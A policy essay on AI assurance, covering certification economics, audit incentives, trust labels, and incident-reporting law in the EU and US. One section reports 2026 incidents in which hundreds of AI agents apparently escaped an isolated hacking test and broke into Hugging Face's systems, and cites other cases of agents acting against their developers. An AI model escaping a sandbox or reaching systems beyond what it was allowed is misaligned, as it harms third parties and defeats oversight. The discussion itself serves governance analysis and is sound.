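Britain has made the most deliberate attempt to improve the supply of assessors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies, about 12,500 jobs and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. The market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Third-party assurance firms are only a small part of this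 market.

The government identified four obstacles:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Professional certificates existed, but no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued any. The roadmap also cites a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the sector in which the system operates. Firms train their own auditors because suitable courses are scarce and expensive.
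- **Information access.** Companies hold back data because they fear for their trade secrets or don't know what an assessor needs.
- **Innovation.** Assessors need new methods for more capable systems, but few developers and assessors do research together, and investors have little reason to pay for it.

The roadmap compares three ways to raise quality. Professional certification or registration would apply to individual assessors, much as a chartered accountant has a personal qualification. Process certification would apply to a method, such as a test for bias, regardless of who carried it out. Accreditation would apply to the assessor's firm.

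Process certification could make results more consistent, but it is slow and expensive. The government cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms did not take part because of the cost. Assurance firms also adapt their methods to each client. Certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and could make the method harder to replace.

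The shortage of standards described earlier hinders accreditation. Firms also offer such different services that one set of requirements is unlikely to fit them all. UKAS was running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but such efforts were still limited.

The government chose to start with people because it thought this would do the most for quality and growth in the near term, and demand for professional recognition was already rising. It suggested auditing as a possible first specialism because it is relatively mature. But it thought a regulated profession would be premature, so it planned to produce a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

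This order makes sense, since someone has to know how to do the work before anyone can certify it. But a qualified person at a badly run firm can still produce a poor audit, and professional certification doesn't make developers share their files. On access to information, the government planned to list what assessors need and then write guidelines, leaving stronger measures for later.

The consortium meant to do this work began in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The trade association techUK leads a separate group that represents industry, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

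BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out five areas of work: skills; ethics and registration; access to information; data standards and international compatibility; and the long-term growth of the profession. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a list of information requirements, and recommendations in the other two areas. So far it has appointed its members and divided up the work, and BCS lists no finished products. The plan doesn't include a test of whether registered assessors find more faults than unregistered ones.

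## What an assurance result tells users and regulators

A hospital that buys a certified triage tool has usually not seen the test behind the certificate. How much the certificate should raise the hospital's trust in the tool depends on how often unsafe tools get the same certificate, which buyers rarely know.

### Why a certificate can carry information

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on sale has a quality of 0.5. That car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.6,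 the better cars leave the market, the average quality falls to 0.3, and a buyer would pay only 0.45. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

A developer that spends heavily on testing its triage tool faces the same problem as the seller of a good used car. If hospitals can't tell that the tool is better tested, they won't pay more for it, and a careless rival can undercut its price. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counteract this problem. A certificate works much like a licence, provided that careless developers can't get one too.

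Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a signal distinguishes good from bad. In his example, an employer would pay 2 to an able worker and 1 to a less able one, but can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker half as much. If the employer pays 2 only to people with at least 1.5 units, the less able would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. The able do, because they spend only 0.75 to gain 1. Education then separates the two groups even if it taught them nothing. If the employer asks for less than one unit, both groups get it and the employer still can't tell them apart.

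To distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, a certificate has to cost more than it is worth to the maker of an unsafe system, but less than it is worth to the maker of a safe one. A fee doesn't achieve this, because both makers pay it. Paperwork is little better, since a company with a poor product can write a procedure manual about as cheaply as a company with a good one. A test on real patient records is more promising, because the maker of a bad tool must either rebuild it or cheat, and both are expensive if the tester is competent.

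In Spence's example, raising the requirement from 1.2 units to 1.8 costs the able workers more and gives the employer no new information. Similarly, once a test separates safe tools from unsafe ones, extra paperwork burdens the makers of safe tools. A government contract, a presumption of conformity or a lower insurance premium makes the certificate worth more to everyone, including makers of unsafe tools, so a test that was hard enough without these rewards may become too easy.

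### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1,000 triage tools are on the market and 700 are safe, meaning that they meet the standard. A certifier tests all of them and passes 95% of the safe ones, which is 665. The value of a pass now depends on how many of the 300 unsafe tools also get through. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a certified tool is safe:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(pass)

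If 70% of tools are safe, and a certifier passes 95% of the safe tools and 20% of the unsafe ones, then the share of certified tools that are safe is 0.95 × 0.7 ÷ (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 92%.

| Unsafe tools that pass | Certificates issued | Chance that a certified tool is safe | Chance that a failed tool is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (60 tools) | 725 | 92% | 13% |
| 60% (180 tools) | 845 | 79% | 23% |
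| 95% (285 tools) | 950 | 70% | 70% |

The certificate in the last row gives buyers no information, because a buyer who knew nothing about a tool would also put the chance at 70%. That certifier still fails 50 tools, so it can truthfully advertise that it rejects applicants.

The table assumes that every maker applies, which makes the certificate look more reliable than it may be. Suppose instead that all the unsafe makers apply, because they need the certificate, but only half of the safe ones do, because the rest already have good reputations. If the certifier passes 60% of unsafe tools, about 333 safe and 180 unsafe tools get certificates. A certified tool then has a 65% chance of being safe and an uncertified one has a 75% chance, so a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified tool. A stricter certifier that passes only 20% of unsafe tools would raise the figure for certified tools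 to 85%, even with the same applicants.

### Why certifiers reveal so little

Buyers could do this arithmetic themselves if certifiers published exact results and error rates, but a certifier might prefer not to. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models markets in which a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Roughly, buyers suspect the worst of anything without a certificate, so makers will pay for one. A mediocre maker will pay for a pass but not for an exact score that shows it is mediocre.

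Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers that award a pass or fail, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The paper also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, compulsory on large appliances, gives the energy use and expected running cost. If this pattern carries over to AI, buyers will probably get exact figures only where a law or a large customer requires them.

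A bare pass also weakens the incentive to improve. Once a developer's tool under-triages fewer than 2% of critically ill patients, a pass/fail certificate gives the developer no reason to get to 1%. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) argues that when makers choose how much to invest in quality, they have no reason to invest unless the certifier reveals something. It also argues that a somewhat noisy disclosure rule can sometimes protect a certifier from bribery and lead to more investment than full disclosure would.

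Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This is a reason not to give one AI certifier a monopoly, but the result assumes that certifiers are honest in whatever they choose to report. Evidence from outside AI suggests that this assumption can be wrong when the company being assessed pays the certifier.

### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online trustworthiness. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared 924 TRUSTe sites with 528,457 other popular sites. The data on how the sites behaved came from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each web form a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that arrived, and installed any downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

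SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Edelman still found a difference after controlling for the sites' popularity and type, and when comparing only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments of themselves. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. The membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour. It fits the explanation that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation and less respectable sites then bought the seal to benefit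 from it.

In response to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. The required changes count somewhat in TRUSTe's favor, because a certifier can do good by making its members improve. The rejection rate is weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether the certifier rejects the right applicants.

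A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. The study therefore measures how useful the seal was to a visitor who took it as a general sign of decent business, not whether TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. Edelman argues that users did see the seal this way, though TRUSTe's terms prohibited them from relying on its certifications. A separate concern is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

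Stricter checks seem to have helped. BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, evaluated applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates in total, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking and analysing the required samples, so some auditors were probably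 not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the real cost.
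- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more.

The repeat readings, or backchecks, showed that audits under the old system were unreliable. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in the air, but the backchecks put only 41% within it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the backchecks placed 19% there. By Bayes' rule, even if auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit, a report of compliance raised the chance that a plant was within it from 41% to at most 44%.

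The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Across all the pollutants, at most about 66% of reported passes could have been correct under the old system, compared with at most about 92% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings.

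The trial is the best evidence available that an auditor's incentives can matter more than credentials, because every auditor in it was certified. It can't show which of the four changes reduced false reporting, since the researchers introduced them together, and some false reporting continued after the reform. A second engineer can check a plant against a numerical pollution limit in an afternoon, but most claims about frontier AI can't be checked that way. Backchecks of an AI audit would need a second team with the same access to the model, which is much harder to arrange than a second inspection of a factory chimney.

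The Gujarat results also cast some doubt on the hope that competition will produce fuller disclosure. Auditors there competed hard to offer plants cheap and favourable reports. For AI assurance, this is a reason to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, or at least to pay someone else to repeat a random share of the work. Codes of ethics and professional registers do not change who chooses the auditor or who pays them.

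### What labels do to people's trust in AI

Even an accurate certificate doesn't help people who ignore it, and it can do harm if they read too much into it. Experiments on AI labels have produced conflicting results about how strongly people react to them.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found in three experiments that a simple "Trustworthy AI" label increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. Labels that also listed the principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect. The first experiment had 128 participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages, and most of them were young and lived in Germany. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, had earlier found a similar increase in a survey, with a larger effect where the stakes were high.

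Other studies found almost no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI seals generally didn't change participants' trust, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Each group was given one of four advisers: a certified human, an automated adviser with no assurance, an automated adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, or an automated adviser with a mathematical proof that it took the customer's preferences into account.

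Neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on participants' trust, although the proof should have been the strongest evidence. Testing covers only the cases someone tries, whereas formal verification can establish that a system has a stated property for every possible input, for instance that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious customer. Participants' trust changed substantially after they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. One result is weak evidence about an adviser, because even a good adviser sometimes loses money.

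People's stated preferences are a poor guide to how well an assurance result informs them. Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71% of investors with experience of automated advisers called certification very important. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification more than any other kind of assurance but understood the verification seals least.

None of this shows that people trust better systems more. When a label on an imaginary system raises trust, researchers learn that the label is persuasive, but it would have been just as persuasive on a bad system. It would be more useful to know whether people rely on good systems more than bad ones. In *Certified But Imperfect*, the vendor OwnYourAI summarizes a relevant online study in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certificates at first raised trust and made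 participants less vigilant, but these effects faded once participants had used the system.

Experience can correct the impression a label gives, but only for faults that users can see. A doctor will soon notice a tool that is wrong one time in five, but a chatbot that helps an attacker once in a million conversations looks fine to nearly everyone who uses it. If a certificate makes users less careful, they may never see the rare and severe failures that would show them their mistake.

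Some evidence suggests that people read more into a label than was tested, although few studies measure this directly. De Almeida and colleagues' longer label raised trust further by listing principles, even though such a list contains no test results. Scharowski and colleagues found that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about the model's performance are harder to address. In that case, people seem to have sensibly distinguished what a label covers from what it doesn't.

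In de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less and were less inclined to use it. Their distrust is justified if the unlabelled system failed a test or its maker avoided one, but it is unfair to a small developer who has a safe product and can't afford certification. A government that promotes a label should therefore probably help small firms with the cost.

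Warnings seem to have weaker effects than endorsements. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Some saw a label disclosing that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw one about the possible effects of sycophancy. Both labels slightly lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither made people feel less understood by the chatbot, and the labels had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A label that only disclosed the use of AI did not significantly change what people thought of the chatbot. A regulator that knows a product is harmful shouldn't expect a warning label to substitute for fixing it.

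### A short cue for users

Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, had mixed views on whether developers should certify their own systems, and thought that metrics could overwhelm end users. The usual response is to give users a badge instead of metrics, which leaves out the information that would stop them from reading too much into it, chiefly what the test covered.

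A nurse could use a short label on an AI triage tool, such as "Under-triaged 16 in 1,000 critically ill adults in tests at four hospitals. Not tested on children. Version 3.2." It takes ten seconds to read, and "not tested on children" will change what a sensible nurse does when a feverish toddler arrives. The hospital's purchasing team needs much more, including results for each test hospital and how many false alarms the tool raises. Patients can do little with these numbers in an emergency. It may be more useful to tell them that the hospital uses AI in triage and whom to ask for a second look.

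The label should name the issuer too, because seals worked in Wischnewski and colleagues' study when people trusted the issuer. But a reputable body with a lax test would produce the misplaced trust that Edelman describes.

It is harder to write a short label for a frontier model without misleading readers. The AI Assurance Levels concisely indicate how deep an audit went, but "AAL-2" looks like a grade for the model. The level would need to appear beside the auditor's conclusion every time, and even then many readers will probably take a higher number to mean a safer product.

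### Evidence that regulators can reopen

Regulators have different needs from users because they must act on a result and defend that action. Suppose a patient with an unusual heart condition dies after the triage tool grades the case as routine. The regulator will want to know whether the test included patients with that condition and how the tool graded them. Nobody can find that out from the final figure of 1.6% alone. If the laboratory also kept the 5,000 test records, the tool's output for each one and the exact version of the tool it tested, an analyst can recalculate the figure for heart patients.

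A regulator that sees only the public summary of a frontier audit can't check whether the auditor's conclusion follows from the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see the full report only "in some cases", which seems too cautious. Confidentiality is a better reason to set strict rules on how regulators store these reports than to keep regulators from reading them.

Regulators can also use results to decide which tools to inspect, and even a mediocre certifier can help with this. The certifier in the earlier table that passes 60% of unsafe tools is poor for buyers, because about one in five of the tools it certifies is unsafe. But it fails few safe tools, so 77% of the tools it fails are unsafe. An agency that can inspect 100 tools a year would find about 30 unsafe ones by choosing at random from the whole market, and about 77 by choosing from those that failed.

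This only works if the regulator hears about failures. A developer that fails an assessment has no reason to say so, and the certifier may have promised to keep the result confidential. Requiring certifiers to report every failed or abandoned assessment would take little work and would also make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient certifier. Missing results deserve attention too. In Gujarat, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, although the official penalty was closure.

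In the same example, an agency that inspected only the tools that failed certification would miss 180 of the 300 unsafe tools, because those 180 have certificates. Exempting certified products from inspection would also make a false certificate more valuable, so makers of unsafe tools would be willing to spend more to get one. The agency therefore needs to recheck some certified tools at random, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Rechecks are also the most direct way to learn how many unsafe tools a certifier lets through.

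In Gujarat, audits were so unreliable that the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Yet in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants, and it generally kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected more reliable reports to reach the regulator. If so, better audits worked because they went to a regulator that could penalise the plants. The same reform would probably achieve less in a country where nobody can penalise an AI developer for a bad result.

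### Does assurance raise trust, and trust raise adoption?

Governments often promote assurance as a way to speed up the use of AI. CDEI described consumer trust as "crucial to widespread adoption" and argued that organisations which don't trust AI systems will be less willing to adopt them. This argument depends on assurance increasing trust and trust increasing use, and CDEI asserted both in its roadmap without testing either.

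The experiments on labels give mixed support to the first link. Assurance can raise trust, at least when people recognise the issuer, but in some well-designed studies it didn't.

For the second link, de Almeida and colleagues found that trust, particularly in a system's competence and reliability, accounted for part of the label's effect on intention to use the system. But intentions are easier to change than behaviour, because ticking "likely to use" in a survey involves no money or risk. The researchers also randomised the label but not trust, so people who are keen on AI in general may simply have scored high on both trust and intention.

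Certification can probably increase adoption, and the TRUSTe case shows that it can do so for products that are worse than average. Hundreds of firms kept renewing their TRUSTe seals, at up to $7,999 a year, and they could easily have tested whether the seal brought in customers by showing it to only some visitors. Edelman also cites research on comparison-shopping sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

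Users can also adopt an AI system without independent assurance. Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model before outsiders published a test of it. They may have trusted Epic because they already used its records system, or they may have adopted the model because it was available.

If buyers adopt AI tools even without assurance, the argument that a country needs assurance to get people to use AI is weaker. A better argument is that assurance helps buyers choose good tools over bad ones. A government that judged its assurance programme by total adoption, or by average trust in surveys, would count a worthless but popular seal as a success. It would learn more by independently testing a sample of certified and uncertified tools and checking whether buyers had moved towards the ones that passed.

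## How monitoring and incident reports change the rules

Test results go out of date once an AI system is in use. In a hospital, the staff who use the system every day may be the first to notice a fault, but other hospitals benefit only if someone who can correct the system or rewrite the standard hears about it.

### The loop, step by step

For the triage tool, the loop starts in the first weeks of live use. The hospital and the developer record a baseline of which patients come in, how often nurses override the tool, and how many critically ill patients it grades too low. Staff then monitor the same figures and report any changes, and the developer investigates and corrects the fault. The standards body decides whether other tools could have the same fault and changes the standard if so. A laboratory then tests tools against the new version.

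| Step | Usual owner | Where information gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set a baseline | Developer and hospital together | The project team leaves without recording what normal looks like |
| Monitor | Hospital | Nobody follows up the patients who were sent home |
| Detect | Nurses and analysts | A nurse corrects the grade and moves on |
| Report | Hospital to developer, developer to regulator | The developer treats the problem as a support request |
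| Investigate | Developer, with the regulator watching | An update has replaced the version that failed |
| Correct | Developer | Other hospitals keep running the old version |
| Revise the standard | Standards body or regulator | The reports sit with an authority that writes no standards |
| Test again | Laboratory | The test set still lacks the kind of patient the tool missed |

Hospitals also need to pool their figures. Suppose one hospital treats 50 critically ill patients a month and the tool normally under-triages 1.6% of them, an average of 0.8 patients a month. An update then doubles the rate. If the hospital investigates whenever it sees at least three such cases in a month, it will notice the change in only about one month in five. Without the update, it would get a false alarm about one month in twenty. Twenty such hospitals together would expect 16 cases a month before the update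 and 32 after it. If they investigated whenever they saw at least 25 cases in a month, they would catch the change in the first month about nine times in ten and get a false alarm roughly once in four years.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a frontier developer to name who within the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements cover who owns each step in the table up to the point of correction, but the last two steps lie outside any one company.

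### Duties and deadlines

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In force for AI in some regulated products; less clear for other systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
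| California's SB 53 | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the duties to monitor those systems and report serious incidents are in a different chapter of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists those duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. For stand-alone systems, the postponed part includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a supplier could argue that it has nothing to report on until December 2027.

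Guidance on monitoring will come later than the duty to monitor. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission now only has to publish guidance, by 2 September 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client briefing, describes the template in that guidance as voluntary.

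The Act's strongest rules cover what happens after a report. The supplier must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A supplier that doesn't yet know everything can send an incomplete report first, so missing information is not a good reason to wait.

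The AI regulator might still never hear of a death linked to the triage tool. If the tool is a medical device, the supplier reports the death under medical device law, and the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The supplier doesn't have to report the death twice, but whoever revises the AI standard will learn of it only if the health regulator passes the report on.

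Under the Act, a failure can lead to a formal challenge to a harmonised standard. When an authority restricts a system that breaks the rules, it must say whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard caused the breach. If another country or the Commission objects, and the Commission then finds the restriction justified and the standard at fault, the Commission must start the EU's formal procedure for challenging a standard. This route is narrow because it requires both an enforcement case and an objection, so near misses that led to no enforcement would not trigger it, however many there were.

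Causation can also be hard to record on a form. *Article 73* covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* discusses a wrong medical analysis, where the harm comes through what a doctor does next. The Commission published the draft guidance with a reporting template in September 2025. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes one system and one event. If a triage tool and a bed-management tool each move borderline patients slightly further back in the queue, some will wait dangerously long, though neither tool's actions look like an incident.

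### The OECD's common fields

Reports from different countries can only be combined if they record the same things. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria in eight groups:

- **Incident metadata:** what happened, when and where, and who is reporting it.
- **Harm details:** the type of harm and how severe it was.
- **People and planet:** who or what the incident affected.
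- **Economic context:** the industry and the use of the system within it.
- **Data and input:** any part that data played.
- **AI model:** any part that the model itself played.
- **Task and output:** what the system was doing and how much autonomy it had.
- **Other information:** relevant facts that fit nowhere else.

Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EU wants its incident reporting to align with the OECD's work. The Federation of American Scientists has criticised the OECD's incident database for lacking a proper taxonomy of incident types and contexts. Common reporting fields could reduce this problem. The Federation also points out that such databases last only as long as the organisations behind them keep funding them, and it proposes a US reporting hub that Congress would establish.

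Common fields make incidents easier to count, but investigators need more detail. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list what they would want to know after a serious failure in testing: how the developer found out, how long that took, whether anything similar had happened before, how hard it was to regain control, and what will change before testing restarts. American state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators add questions by rule and investigate when the answers are inadequate.

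### Assurance that continues after release

Several proposals from 2026 would keep checks running for as long as a system is in use. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026) proposes four "pillars" for British government departments: checks before deployment, a baseline when the system goes live, monitoring and response, and a channel for sharing lessons between departments. The paper compares this model with NIST's risk framework, the OECD's AI principles, the EU AI Act and Britain's AI Playbook for officials. All four documents cover checks before release at least partly, three of them in detail. Only the EU Act explicitly covers a baseline, and none sets up a working channel for sharing lessons between organisations.

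That comparison is useful but rests on one person's reading. The paper discloses that its author runs a company that sells tools for two of the four pillars. About six discussions with officials shaped the model, and no department has piloted it. The paper sketches a trial in three to five departments, with at least 18 months of measurement after adoption. Among other measures, it proposes counting how many purchasing terms changed because of evidence from live systems. This measure deserves wider use, because a department that collects incident reports for two years and changes no contract has probably learned little from them.

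Under CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for the British public sector, each service has one accountable owner and sets its performance thresholds before launch. If performance falls below the lower threshold, the service must pause. Anyone who updates a model must record the change. When an outside supplier changes a model, the default is to pause the service until someone has revalidated it.

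CDDO's model sets a default minimum task accuracy of 95% for the highest of its four risk tiers, but a tool could meet that minimum while missing every critically ill patient. If 2% of the people arriving at an emergency department are critically ill, a tool that graded everyone as routine would be right 98% of the time. A hospital would have to set a separate limit on under-triage, which the model's rules allow. CDDO released the model only in May 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether departments really pause a popular service.

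*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) describes a framework that automates more of the work. It borrows from computer security, where companies moved from yearly checklists to continuous monitoring of their defences. The method turns a rule into a claim, links the claim to a control, and collects evidence that the control works. Software records each test as a pass or a fail, and a claim fails as soon as the control it depends on fails. The software also combines the results for a system, an organisation or a whole sector.

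Lupo and colleagues have applied the method to one case, matching the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They also rated it "posture-ready" on a benchmark they designed themselves, so the rating gives little evidence of whether the method finds faults. A pass/fail record also hides detail, as a bare certificate does. A tool whose under-triage rate rises gradually from 1.1% to 1.9% passes every month under a 2% limit, even though the trend should cause concern.

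In *Operationalising AI Safety*, a report from National Law University Delhi, Dash, Choudaha and colleagues (2026) connect monitoring, incident reports, user feedback, human oversight, audits and retraining. The report synthesises existing practice and has not been tested as a method. The team favours retraining models regularly on recent data so that accuracy doesn't decline as conditions change. But retraining can make a triage tool that predicts deaths less accurate unless someone first corrects for the tool's own influence on the data. Patients whom the tool marks as urgent get treated sooner and more of them survive, so the new data make them look less urgent than they were.

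Of these proposals, only the posture framework has a worked application, and it is small. The general principle has better support from other fields. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) cites research finding that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is tied to standard corrective actions. Similarly, American drug regulators can respond to reports with a new warning label or, in extreme cases, by taking a drug off the market.

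### The 2026 testing incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had left an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026), whereas earlier accounts had put the number at one or two.

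Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures, and Anthropic's covered four cases, as Mascellino reports.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty in the United States to report the July incident. The laws of California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident" that has four categories. Three require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met every condition. They also point out that the duty to report can depend on whether a model was deceptive, which a company often can't know until someone has investigated.

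OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law covered this incident but may not cover the next one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials said at the end of July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

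The White House Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Under one clause in its first layer of controls, companies should make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The wording closely matches the incidents, so the disclosure led to a new written commitment, and quickly by the standards of rule-making.

Investigation was the strongest step because outsiders examined the July incident and corrected the account of its scale, though this still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR wants companies to log such behaviour systematically and submit the worst cases to independent root-cause inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

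METR had documented dozens of other cases across the major companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions, but there is no public count of the test runs those cases came from. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such behaviour happens once in a thousand runs or once in a million, or whether it has become rarer since July.

The final two steps were also incomplete. The accord's clause sets a goal but no test or pass mark for meeting it. A proper revision would specify how a developer must isolate a model during a dangerous test and what monitoring must stop it. It would also require someone to try the new defences before testing resumed. Without these requirements, a company can truthfully say it has kept the promise until another agent escapes.

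### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose hospitals have 1,000 incidents with AI tools in a year, detect 40% of them and report a quarter of those. The regulator receives 100 reports. The next year the tools improve and incidents fall to 800, but hospitals detect 60% of them because monitoring is better, and report half of those because the form is simpler. The regulator now receives 240 reports, more than twice as many as the year before, even though incidents fell by a fifth.

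The opposite case is more dangerous. If incidents rise to 1,500, detection stays at 40%, and a well-publicised lawsuit cuts reporting to 10% of detected incidents, the regulator receives 60 reports and may conclude that safety is improving.

Low reporting is normal in older fields. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. If reporting rose from 6% to 12%, the number of reports would double even if the drugs caused no more side effects than before.

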